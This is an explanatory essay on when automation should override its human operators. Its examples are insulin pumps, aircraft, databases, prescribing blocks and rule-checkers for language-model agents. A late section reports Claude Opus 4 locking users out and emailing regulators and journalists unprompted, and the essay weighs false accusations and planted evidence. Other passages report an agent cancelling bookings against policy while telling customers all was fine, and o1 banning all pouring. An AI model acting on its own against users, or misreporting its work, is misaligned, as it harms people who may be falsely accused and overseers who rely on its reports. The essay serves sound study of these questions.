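People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar (glucose). Many wear a pump that delivers insulin continuously under the skin. Too much insulin can push glucose so low that the wearer becomes confused, has a seizure or loses consciousness. This often happens during sleep.

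An insulin pump with a "threshold suspend" function overrides its own programme. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and if the reading falls to a preset level, the pump sounds an alarm and stops delivering insulin for up to two hours. The wearer can restart it at any time. If nobody responds, it restarts by itself, because going without insulin for too long is also dangerous.

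The main randomised trial is Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*. It enrolled 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had already had low glucose at night. For three months, 121 used a pump with the suspend function and 126 used one without it. Both groups had glucose sensors, so the trial comes close to measuring the effect of adding a takeover to a warning.

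| | With suspension | Without suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Night-time low-glucose events per person per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of an event (depth × duration, mg/dL × minutes) | 980 | 1,568 |
| People with a severe episode | 0 | 4 |
| People with ketoacidosis | 0 | 0 |

Events were 32% less frequent and, by the combined measure of depth and duration, 37.5% smaller. It is reassuring that there was no ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid that can follow a lack of insulin, and that long-term average glucose changed by similar amounts in both groups. But three months and 121 people are too few to rule out a rare harm, and the difference between four severe episodes and none could be chance. The participants also knew which pump they had, and the trial counted events with the same kind of sensor that triggered the suspensions.

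Suspension reduced low glucose but did not eliminate it, partly because insulin already under the skin keeps working after the pump stops. The pump cannot supply sugar to offset that insulin. Later pumps therefore forecast glucose, typically about half an hour ahead, and suspend insulin before glucose falls to the limit.

Many current pumps raise or lower the insulin dose every few minutes, though most still rely on the wearer to enter meals. In a six-month trial of one such system with 168 people, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) found that its users spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61%, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The users' time with low glucose fell slightly.

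### What a wrong glucose reading does

Glucose sensors measure glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags several minutes behind blood glucose, and their readings are commonly off by about a tenth. Lying on a sensor can also make it read falsely low. A false low reading can make a suspend-only pump pause insulin needlessly. Sherr and colleagues (2014) tested the effect of such pauses by stopping pumps for two hours on randomly chosen nights when glucose was not low. The participants woke with higher glucose, but without a worrying rise in ketones, the acids that cause ketoacidosis.

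One pause therefore does little harm, but a lasting error can be dangerous. In November 2025 the manufacturer Abbott warned that some of its sensors could give falsely low readings for long periods, which can lead people to eat too much sugar or skip insulin. Abbott had received reports of seven deaths worldwide that might be linked to the fault.

If a pump can also increase the dose, a falsely high sensor reading may lead it to deliver insulin the wearer doesn't need. That may cause low blood sugar, which suspending insulin was meant to prevent. Designers limit how much insulin the pump can add, and pumps generally return to a preset rate when they lose the sensor signal.

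### When the violation disables the operator

The three systems differ in ways that go a long way towards explaining their rules:

| | NASA gas transfer | King Air | Insulin suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to serious harm | Usually hours | Minutes | Tens of minutes to hours |
| Operator's likely condition | Alert, outside the chamber | Possibly confused or unconscious | Often asleep, possibly confused |
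| Can the remedy be reversed? | Usually | Yes, until the aircraft lands | Yes, though restarted insulin acts slowly |
| Cost of a false positive | A spoiled repair or experiment, or gas released near people | Disrupted air traffic and an unnecessary automatic landing | Higher glucose for some hours |

The operator's condition deserves the most weight, because some violations impair the operator. A pilot without enough oxygen may feel well while losing the ability to judge, whereas a driver about to hit an obstacle can think as clearly as before. At 25,000 feet, a person typically has three to five minutes of useful consciousness, according to *Autoland in Practice*, by the training company BGS. The loss of oxygen can be hard to notice. When the instructor Joe Casey secretly disables the pressurisation before a training flight, his trainees usually climb without realising anything is wrong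 until a warning lights up at 10,000 feet.

This lowers the override threshold. Suppose an uncorrected pressure failure does 1,000 units of harm, a false takeover does 1, and a takeover during a real failure always works. If pilots correct 99% of failures, *G* is 10 and the system should take over when the probability of a real failure exceeds 9%. But suppose one pilot in ten doesn't get a mask on in time and then can't correct the failure. Pilots now correct only 0.9 × 0.99 = 89% of failures, so *G* rises to 109 and the threshold drops to 0.9%. A designer who measured pilots' skill in a simulator with ordinary air would set the threshold ten times too high.

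The time a crew has to respond also varies between aircraft. IFATCA reports that the Airbus A350 starts an automatic descent if the crew has not reacted within 15 seconds of a pressure warning. The King Air's automation instead descends first, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and then gives the crew time to respond before it commits to a landing. It levels off at 15,000 feet, which is above the mountains of the continental United States, but the air there is still thin enough to set off the alarm, so a pilot without a mask may not have fully recovered when the wait ends.

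Impairment also makes an operator's refusal harder to interpret. In the 737 MAX example, a pilot's resistance lowered the probability of a real stall from 50% to 10%, because a pilot was nine times as likely to resist a false alarm as a real one. Suppose that a confused operator would resist help in 60% of real emergencies, and a healthy one in 90% of false alarms. Resistance then lowers the probability only from 50% to 40%.

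Neither Autoland nor the pump tests whether the person cancelling it is thinking clearly. A confused pilot who keeps touching the controls could hold off the inactivity trigger indefinitely, and a confused pump wearer can restart the insulin. A designer could require a short task before accepting a cancellation, but that would also delay a healthy pilot trying to stop a false takeover.

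## What changes when the requirement protects data or rules?

With some important exceptions, software that protects data can override its operator often and at little risk, because records usually stay unchanged when a database rejects a command. Stopping an insulin pump is riskier because the wearer's glucose keeps changing.

Data integrity means that records are accurate, complete and consistent with one another, and change only in permitted ways. A program can check only part of this. For example, it can confirm that every invoice belongs to a customer in the database, but not that the customer owes the money.

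### A bulk deletion

Suppose a company's database enforces the rule that every invoice must belong to an existing customer. An administrator tries to delete the records of 1,200 customers who have bought nothing for ten years, but 30 of them still have invoices.

The database usually rejects the *transaction*, a group of changes that it makes either completely or not at all. Deleting these customers would leave some invoices without an owner, so the database cancels the whole deletion and reports the broken rule. All 1,200 customers remain, including the 1,170 who could have been deleted safely.

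The software can also *hold the command for confirmation*, for example by making any deletion of more than 500 records wait for a second administrator. If it finds invoices with no owner, the data is already damaged, and new changes could spread the damage. It can then *switch to read-only*, so people can view records but not change them until someone has investigated.

If a bad deletion has already gone through, the remaining option is to *restore an earlier state*. Suppose the deletion happened at 3 p.m. and someone noticed at 5 p.m. Restoring a backup from 2 a.m. would lose 15 hours of everyone's work. If the company also keeps a log of every change, it can restore the backup, replay the logged changes up to just before 3 p.m., and lose only two hours of work.

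The invoice rule protects consistency, but it doesn't necessarily protect the data. Many databases have a setting that deletes a customer's invoices along with the customer. With this setting on, if the administrator forgot the ten-year condition, the same command would delete all the customers and their invoices without breaking the rule, because an empty database is consistent. The limit of 500 records would catch this mistake.

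### Why refusing is often enough

If a database meets its rules before a command, it still meets them after refusing that command. In the terms of the Simplex architecture, doing nothing is a backup controller that nearly always works for a database. An airliner can't rely on doing nothing, because it keeps moving. At 250 metres per second, it would travel 2.5 kilometres while its software waited ten seconds for the pilot to confirm something.

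Other people and programs may change the data while a command waits. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in software agents that run on language models. In one of their examples, an agent reads that a dataset has passed validation and decides to release it, but another program marks the validation as failed before the agent does so.

Researchers tested several safeguards on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and deliberately made changes at the worst moment. Checking first and writing afterwards led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. Checks that formed part of the write itself blocked every hazard they covered.

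The results also depend on what the check compares. A version check blocks a write if the record's version number has gone up since the agent read it. This blocked 80% of writes that were still safe, because even adding a harmless note to the record raises the number. A check of the conditions that matter, such as whether validation has passed, blocked none of the safe writes but let through all five additional hazards that its written conditions didn't cover.

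The version check became unreliable when the agent supplied the version number. Some language models wrote a different number from the one they had read, and unsafe writes got through in 4.9% of decisions. No unsafe writes got through when the surrounding software kept its own record of the number. A monitor should therefore avoid getting its evidence from the operator it is checking.

### A prescribing block that worked too well

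Refusing a doctor's order also leaves things as they were, with the patient still ill. In 2006, Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania began testing a block on prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Doctors see so many computer warnings that they tend to ignore them, so Strom wanted to try something firmer.

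The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to one of two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned anyone who ordered both drugs, as the hospitals already did. In the other group, the computer refused the order. This block was a soft protection that was deliberately inconvenient to get past, which is why Penn Medicine calls it a "nearly hard stop". HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes two ways past it: recording that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection, or calling the pharmacist.

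| | Block | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously help that denying it to the control group would be unethical. It later allowed the trial on condition that someone monitored it for harm. The monitoring found four patients in the block group whose treatment had been delayed, two for each drug, and the trial ended early, after six months. The delays lasted up to three days, according to IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but HealthExec quotes Strom as saying the intervention "later caused harm".

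It is hard to tell whether the block did more good than harm. Clinicians facing the block dropped the drug after 111 of the 194 alerts. If they had behaved like the control group, they would have dropped it after about 26. The block therefore changed about 85 orders, or about 21 for each delay that the monitoring found. These figures don't show how many bleeds it prevented. The measure of success is also flawed, because it would count a case where the clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed.

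The designers allowed for only one medical reason to prescribe both drugs, and any other reason required a phone call. Penn Medicine notes that about 300 patients a year were still receiving both, sometimes with good reason.

### Later evidence on prescribing blocks

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, most of which did not block the prescription. Prescribing improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomised studies but in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, so the weaker studies may have exaggerated the benefit. Strom's trial is one of those eight. Only 11 of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

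Blocks are now used on a large scale. *Descriptive analysis of prescription interception patterns* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hospital in Changchun, China, checked about 2.3 million outpatient prescriptions in 2024 and blocked 53,259, or one in 43. The doctor had to change a blocked prescription before it could go ahead. The paper describes these blocks as confined to "explicit, high-risk errors that require no clinical judgment". Yet 55% of them were for courses of treatment longer than the rules allowed, and the drug blocked most often was duloxetine, an antidepressant that many people take for months or years. Some of those long prescriptions may have been reasonable, but a count of blocks can't show how many.

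Converting existing warnings into blocks would be risky for the same reason. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that clinicians sometimes override more than 90% of medication alerts. If they are usually right to do so, replacing the alerts with blocks would mostly stop good prescriptions.

A hospital can instead block orders more or less strictly depending on how dangerous they are. *Establishment and application of China's first pediatric rational medication intelligent decision system* describes software that flatly refuses orders known to cause serious harm to children. For the next most dangerous orders, the doctor writes down a reason and a pharmacist approves or rejects the order. A patient with unusual needs can then still get the drug, as long as a pharmacist is available quickly.

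### Rules that stop another automated agent

The operator may also be an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out tasks by using tools such as a booking system. These tools often accept any command in the right format. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in customer service for a simulated airline. In 78% of its failures, the agent left the database wrong and no tool reported an error. For example, it could cancel a booking against the airline's policy, then tell the customer that there was no problem.

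Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a system for catching such actions. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response to enforce. Two of their examples are:

| | Bank transfer | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to transfer money | The robot is about to pour a liquid |
| Check | The recipient is not a family member | The target is not on a list of things that may get wet |
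| Enforce | Ask the user to approve | Stop |

AgentSpec can step in before the agent acts, after the agent sees the result of an action, and when it finishes the task. AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or tell the language model to reconsider. Reconsidering is the weakest response because it relies on the same model that made the mistake.

Wang and colleagues tested handwritten rules on an agent that writes and runs computer code, giving it 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 to be harmless, so about one flag in six was a false positive. The rules did not flag the other 89 programs. In 58 of these, the agent had not written the requested flaw, which leaves up to 31 missed violations. Most of those were in one category, code that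 leaks secrets indirectly.

In a second test, a simulated household robot received both dangerous and safe instructions. With the rules on, it completed none of the dangerous tasks. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of the safe tasks it completed without them.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. When told to prevent harmful pouring, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. It is unclear how many dangers o1's rules missed, because Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped 95.56% of risky cases but also give a recall of 70.96%, and recall normally means the share of risky cases caught.

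### When the rule itself is wrong

A rule-checker enforces bad rules as strictly as good ones. Reddy and colleagues wrote several checks for their airline agent that looked at the database before allowing a change. The cancellation check was right all 161 times it blocked something, but the baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. A set of four checks, including these two, raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, with nearly all of the gain coming from the cancellation check. Blocking a change didn't always help the agent finish its work. In one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed every time.

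In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) studied how such errors arise when a language model turns a company's written policy into rules. A shop's policy told agents to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. The resulting draft rule blocked every tool until the identity was confirmed, including the tools for confirming it, so the agent could never have started. Structural faults of this general kind appeared in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for the shop. The NOMOS software found them automatically by comparing each rule with a list of the tools and what they do.

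Other bad rules run without errors but forbid the wrong thing. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The draft rule reversed this and forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recordings of an agent that had worked without any rules. In conversations that had ended successfully, the draft rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

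With the corrected rules in place, the airline agent made 116 changes to the database instead of 353, and the number that violated the policy fell from 234 to 3. The number that followed the policy fell only from 119 to 113, which suggests that the rules mostly stopped violations.

Designers also have to decide whether to allow or block a command when a check can't reach an answer. Reddy and colleagues let the command through if the check crashes. In NOMOS, a rule that requires the customer's approval blocks the command until there is a record of that approval, and the agent's claim that the customer approved isn't enough.

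Some violations appear only across a series of steps, each harmless by itself. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests monitors that follow the whole sequence and finds that their value depends as much on what the logs record as on how the rules are written. In its results, as cited by Zheng and colleagues, general-purpose rules flagged about 70% of the harmful sequences but also 29.3% of the harmless ones. A monitor with those error rates might help choose which runs a person should review, but it would be a poor basis for stopping an agent automatically.

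### When an AI agent acts against its user

All these systems apply rules that a person or a language model wrote in advance. An AI agent can also decide for itself that its user is doing something wrong and take control away from them. The user is then the operator, and the language model is both the monitor and the backup controller.

In May 2025, Anthropic described such behaviour in tests of its model Claude Opus 4. The testers put the model in invented situations where its users were committing serious wrongdoing, and gave it command-line access and instructions such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". The model frequently locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. With subtler instructions, it took similar but somewhat less extreme steps.

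In one test, the model managed information for a fictional drug company and was instructed to follow its conscience even where this conflicted with normal procedures. While answering a simple question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a drug trial from the regulator. Before the simulated user could step in, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and a government inspector, copying another regulator and a news organisation.

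Earlier models behaved in similar ways. Anthropic used an automated classifier to search 414 test transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly asked for. It found 58 cases for Claude Opus 4, 45 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 42 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 36 for Claude Sonnet 4. These totals include actions other than reports to the authorities, and they describe models from 2025, a year before Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 came out.

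### Could the agent be wrong?

Because the drug company's fraud was real within the story, the test shows the model was willing to act but doesn't show that it can tell guilty users from innocent ones. Anthropic called this kind of intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned it could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action in ethically doubtful situations.

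An agent usually sees only part of an organisation's records. A memo about hiding deaths could be part of a training exercise, test data, or an allegation that investigators have already dismissed. Such material may be rare, but serious fraud is also rare, so false accusations can outnumber correct ones. Suppose that agents work in a million offices, 1,000 of which hide a serious fraud, and that the agents recognise 80% of the frauds. If 0.5% of the honest offices hold files that look like fraud, the agents would make 800 correct accusations and about 5,000 false ones.

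Someone might also plant the evidence. In its email, the model cited an internal memo, the original trial data, records of three deaths and the minutes of a board meeting. Anyone able to plant one of these in the company's files could probably have planted all four. Their agreement adds little evidence if they share a cause, as with three identical sensors beside the same fan. A rival or an angry employee could plant false records to make a company's own agent act against it.

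The argument for acting anyway is that the user may be the wrongdoer. Asking the user for permission normally guards against a false alarm, but asking a wrongdoer would warn them. In the test, the company planned to destroy the original data on a set date, so waiting could have made the fraud impossible to prove. The patients at risk had no part in the conversation. A human analyst who found the same files and said nothing might share the blame.

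This argument supports some actions much better than others, because the override threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An agent that wrongly declines to help write a false report does little harm, since the user can explain the situation or do the work without it. Wrongly locking someone out of a system does more harm, especially in a hospital or a power station, though someone can usually reverse it. An email accusing named people of causing deaths can't be taken back once a journalist has read it, so it needs far stronger evidence than an agent is likely to find in one set of files. An employer could also decide in advance whom the agent may tell, such as a compliance officer, who could check the documents against sources the agent can't access.

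## Should the human always have the last word?

Whoever has final authority makes the decision that stands when operator and machine disagree and neither gives way. An employer settles this question in advance for one case by deciding whom an AI agent may tell about a suspected fraud. Many engineers and pilots think the human's decision should always stand. Their critics mostly agree that people should choose the goals and set the limits. The two sides disagree about who should prevail once a conflict arises, and their arguments concern who knows more at that moment, who is accountable for the result, and whether anyone can consent to an override beforehand.

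### Responsibility and command

Charles Billings, a physician who studied cockpit automation at NASA, gave the best-known defence of human authority in his book *Aviation Automation* (1997). He argued that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. To command the automation, the pilot must be involved in what it does, and to be involved, the pilot must be informed, so the automation must also be predictable and show what it is doing.

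The argument for giving the human the last word is strongest when something happens that the designers failed to foresee. They set the rules for an override years before the flight, while the pilot can see what is happening that day. If the machine can still take control, the pilot may be blamed for a result they could not prevent.

Inagaki and Sheridan reply that people have limits, and that authority is of little use without time to exercise it. They ask whether a machine that detects a driver doing something dangerous should do nothing and assume the driver must have a good reason. In the earlier braking example, a driver warned only 29 metres from the obstacle has full authority but no time to use it. They add that it may be unwise to blame people in such cases just because they formally had control.

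Inagaki proposes three layers of help. The car first makes the traffic easier to understand, then warns the driver if their behaviour doesn't fit the traffic, and takes control only if the mismatch continues or little time is left. The driver keeps final authority through the first two layers, so Inagaki and Billings disagree only about the last few seconds. But a mistaken takeover in those seconds is hard to undo. Inagaki himself thinks it unrealistic to expect a driver to notice that emergency braking has gone wrong, judge it and intervene before it is over. A right to cancel the braking may therefore give the driver no real authority.

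### When a machine does better by disobeying

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the question with a mathematical model in which a human and a robot want the same outcome, but only the human knows what it is. The robot estimates what the human wants from the current order and earlier ones, then decides whether to obey.

The human sometimes gives the wrong order, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The probability of ordering action *a* is proportional to

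**exp(Q(a) ÷ β)**

where *Q(a)* is the value of the action to the human and *β* measures how erratic the human is. When *β* is close to zero, the human nearly always gives the best order. When it is very large, the orders are almost random.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's *autonomy advantage* as the average value of what it does minus the average value of what the human ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. They prove that the advantage is never negative for a robot that has a correct model and acts on its best estimate of the human's wishes. The advantage is positive unless the human always gives the best order, in which case the robot always obeys.

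A small example shows why. Suppose that a car has two speed settings, normal and slow, and its owner always prefers one of them. The car starts with no idea which. She chooses a setting each morning and picks the wrong one on one morning in five. After a single order for "normal", there is an 80% chance that she prefers it, so the car should obey. But if she orders "normal" three times and then "slow", the odds that she prefers normal are

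(0.8 ÷ 0.2)³ × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 16 to 1

or about 94%. The car serves her better by ignoring the fourth order. In the long run, an obedient car would use the right setting on 80% of mornings, while a car that follows her inferred preference would approach 100%.

If she made more mistakes, the car would eventually gain more by disobeying, but it would take longer to learn what she wanted. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations.

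### When the machine's model leaves something out

Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. Suppose the owner wants the normal speed setting on dry mornings and the slow one in snow, but the car's model of her preferences ignores the weather. The car will then treat her orders to slow down in snow as mistakes.

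| Situation | Right setting if the car always obeys | Right setting if it follows the inferred preference |
|---|---|---|
| Owner never errs, no snow | 100% | 100% |
| Owner errs one time in five, no snow | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Same owner, snow on 10% of mornings | 80% | 90% |
| Same owner, snow on 30% of mornings | 80% | 70% |

The advantage of disobeying disappears once snow is more common than the owner's mistakes, and it can disappear sooner if errors in snow are more serious. Suppose that a wrong setting does 1 unit of harm on a dry morning and 5 on a snowy one, and that it snows on 10% of mornings. Obeying then causes an average of 0.2 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5) = 0.28 units of harm a morning. Disobeying causes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, even though the disobedient car is right more often.

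In the simulations, robots whose models lacked something the human cared about disobeyed too much, and some did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still gained the full advantage in the end. Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for a bad model. Suppose a car can travel at 60, 80 or 100 km/h, and its model assumes that the owner likes either more speed or less. Neither preference makes 80 the best choice, so the car would refuse every order for 80, even from an owner who wanted a compromise between speed and comfort. In the test, the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one separately, whether any preference allowed by its model would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail this check,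 the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, the test helped robots whose models were missing features and did not make the others perform worse.

However, the test would not detect the missing snow. There are only two settings, so a preference for one or the other can explain any single order.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their evidence comes from simulated humans and from decisions that don't affect later ones, whereas a crash can affect later decisions. Their measure of success also depends on which preferences the model includes. If the owner values being obeyed for its own sake, a model that omits this preference is missing a feature too.

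### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft makers disagree about whether the pilot or the designer knows better. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with full flight-envelope protection, software that keeps an aircraft within its structural and aerodynamic limits. Its protection is close to hard, meaning that the aircraft normally won't exceed the limits however forcefully the pilot pulls, although the crew can switch to a mode with less protection. Boeing's 777 has soft protection, which lets a pilot exceed the limits by using enough force.

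Boeing's approach allows for emergencies in which pilots can save the aircraft only by exceeding its limits. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell almost vertically. The crew recovered at about 10,000 feet by pulling roughly twice the load the aircraft was designed for, which damaged the tail. A hard limit would have prevented that pull. Airbus answered that an A320 would never have fallen, because its software would have kept it level after the engine failed. Both arguments can be right, since a protection that prevents most emergencies may still make a rare one worse.

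Hard limits can also give pilots more freedom. A pilot who knows that the software will prevent a stall can pull the stick fully back at once instead of feeling for the limit. In January 2009, a US Airways A320 lost both engines and came down in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The stall protection let the captain pull fully back just before the plane touched the water.

But the software needs accurate data. In June 2009, ice probably blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330. The computers rejected the sensors' readings and switched to a mode without stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall, and all 228 people on board died. On the Qantas flight described earlier, false data instead triggered an unnecessary protection.

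Comparing accident rates would not settle which approach is safer, because the two makers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

### Three Mile Island

People can also override a machine that is right. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, letting cooling water escape from the reactor system. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later. A few minutes after that, the operators shut down one pump and greatly reduced the flow from the other.

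The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency cooling because a gauge showed that the tank regulating the system's pressure was filling up, and they had been trained not to let it fill completely. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the command to close had been sent. About half the reactor core melted. A presidential commission later concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

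Hard protection that kept the pumps running would therefore very probably have prevented the meltdown. But a rule that never let operators stop the pumps would also be dangerous, because emergency pumps can start on a false signal and overfilling the system can damage it. The override would also have needed the right measurement, because a monitor that relied on the same gauge as the operators would not have detected their error.

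A better measurement was the gap between the water's temperature and its boiling point at that pressure. After the accident, the US nuclear regulator told operators not to cut back the emergency flow until the water was at least 50°F (28°C) below boiling and other conditions were met. Operators still controlled the switch, but they were no longer allowed to use it based on the gauge alone.

### Germanwings Flight 9525

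Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who were trying to protect the reactor, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 deliberately crashed his aircraft on 24 March 2015. He locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. About ten minutes later, the A320 hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

The aircraft's hard limits did not help, because it stayed within them as it flew towards the ground. Its terrain alarm sounded, but an alarm only helps if the pilot wants to survive. Milli and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that the human and the machine have the same goal.

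A system like Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter aircraft away from the ground, could have stopped the first descent if the co-pilot had been unable to switch it off. But he would still have been at the controls and could have tried something else. To save the passengers, the system would probably have had to shut him out completely and land the plane itself.

Such a system would also make mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pilot tries to crash one flight in 100 million, and that the system wrongly locks out the crew on one flight in 10 million. It would lock out ten innocent crews for every pilot who tried to crash. If it saved every flight that a pilot tried to crash, it would still save lives overall unless more than one in ten of the false lockouts ended in a crash. The case for the system is therefore better than the number of false alarms suggests, but the calculation leaves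 out attackers, who might learn to trigger the lockout or take over whatever controls the landing.

"The human" may also be more than one person, as on this flight. The cockpit door let whoever was inside refuse entry, which was meant to keep out hijackers but here kept out the captain. Soon after the crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended having at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, which relies on a second person to check the first. The agency relaxed this advice in 2016.

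### Who answers for the result?

Billings concluded that people who are responsible must have authority. Authority could still move away from the driver if responsibility moved with it. A carmaker that decides the driver cannot cancel an override could also accept responsibility for what the override does. It would be unfair to keep blaming a driver who can no longer prevent the harm.

The maker's responsibility also shows that most overrides are conflicts between people too. The person present is in conflict with those who chose the requirement, the threshold and the response earlier, usually with more time to think but less knowledge of the situation.

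Specialists interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) objected to the assumption that control mainly flows from human to robot. They described situations, especially under time pressure or after an error, in which the robot must temporarily supersede the human. The paper itself treats the human's override as the final layer of control when automated safeguards fail. It sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers, and eleven of them concern overriding the automation or shutting it down. The researchers interviewed only five specialists, so the objections suggest disagreement in the field but don't show how widespread it is.

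### Does consent in advance count?

Someone who sets the glucose level at which an insulin pump will stop has agreed to be overridden later. This kind of override is the easiest to defend because the person who loses control requested it. Their consent matters most when they foresaw the situation and may be unable to decide once it arrives, and less when they are alert and have learned something new.

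An owner's or designer's consent is weaker. An airline can choose an aircraft with hard limits, and a pilot who takes the job knows about them, but few passengers have considered them. A driver who borrows a car may not know that it can brake by itself.

The simulator experiments described earlier, which Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai published in 2007 and 2008, suggest that drivers would accept automatic braking more readily than blocked lane changes. The simulated computer never erred, so greater accuracy probably wouldn't make drivers more willing to have lane changes blocked. The experiments are limited as evidence about authority because nobody could get hurt in the simulator. Acceptance also doesn't show whether a system is justified, since many people would accept one that was too lenient with them.

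Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project was run jointly by government, industry and universities. According to Inagaki, guidelines it drew up between 1996 and 2000 required assistance systems to act in line with the driver's intent and to let the driver override them. A system can easily meet both requirements when the driver has merely failed to brake, but it provides no protection if it follows a driver's intent to do something dangerous.

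### A person's own body and home

Most of the people in these examples could endanger others. The case for human authority is stronger when the person refusing the machine's help is the main one at risk, and when the machine acts on that person's body or controls movement around the home.

A robotic wheelchair may slow, steer or stop to avoid a collision. The NavChair, which researchers at the University of Michigan developed in the 1990s, steered around obstacles while roughly following the user's joystick. The distance it normally kept from obstacles made doorways hard to pass through, so it had a separate mode for them. Keeping that distance is also a problem when someone wants to pull up to a table or push a door open with the footrest. Unlike a driver, who can get out of a stopped car and walk, a wheelchair user may be stuck if the chair won't move.

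But an override can also give people freedom they would not otherwise have. Care homes sometimes keep residents with dementia or poor sight from using powered wheelchairs, for fear that they will hit someone. These residents may be allowed a powered chair only if it can stop itself. A reasonable design could stop the chair for a staircase or another person but only slow it down near furniture, where a bump does little harm.

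Medicine is harder, because giving it against someone's will interferes with the body directly. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, wrote rules for an imaginary care robot whose user refuses a medicine:

| Medicine | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler | Gives it and calls for support immediately |
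| Critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic | Stands off for two hours, then gives it and calls for support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical, but refused ten times | Calls for support and resets the count |

Townsend and colleagues stress that people make the moral choice and the robot only carries it out. They want doctors, carers and patients to help decide which principle comes first. They also suggest that those who write the rules imagine they don't know what position they will occupy and might turn out to be the patient. This is hypothetical consent in advance, and the actual patient may never have agreed.

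The rules don't consider whether the user understands the decision, so a robot following them would treat a clear-headed refusal and a confused one alike. In England and the United States, among other places, adults who can understand a decision about treatment may generally refuse it even if they will die as a result. The user may also have information that the robot lacks. Townsend and colleagues give insulin as an example of a critical medicine, but someone whose blood sugar is already low is right to refuse it, because a dose could kill them. So it would be safer for the robot to call a person first and leave the medicine alone until that person has spoken to the user.

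People can make mistakes when they turn such rules into code, as with the aircraft requirements described earlier. In the English version, the two-hour delay covers medicines of moderate or low urgency. The coded version applies it only when urgency is below medium, so the robot would give a medicine of medium urgency within a minute. The code also lets the robot act at any time within the two hours, although the English version requires it to wait until they have passed.

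Townsend and colleagues did not test the robot with patients and left interviews with care professionals for future work. They also do not claim that the choices in their rules are morally correct. Their paper is therefore better evidence of how to write down a decision about authority than of what the decision should be.

### What the law requires on the road

The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if a human must always be in control, automatic braking is not allowed.

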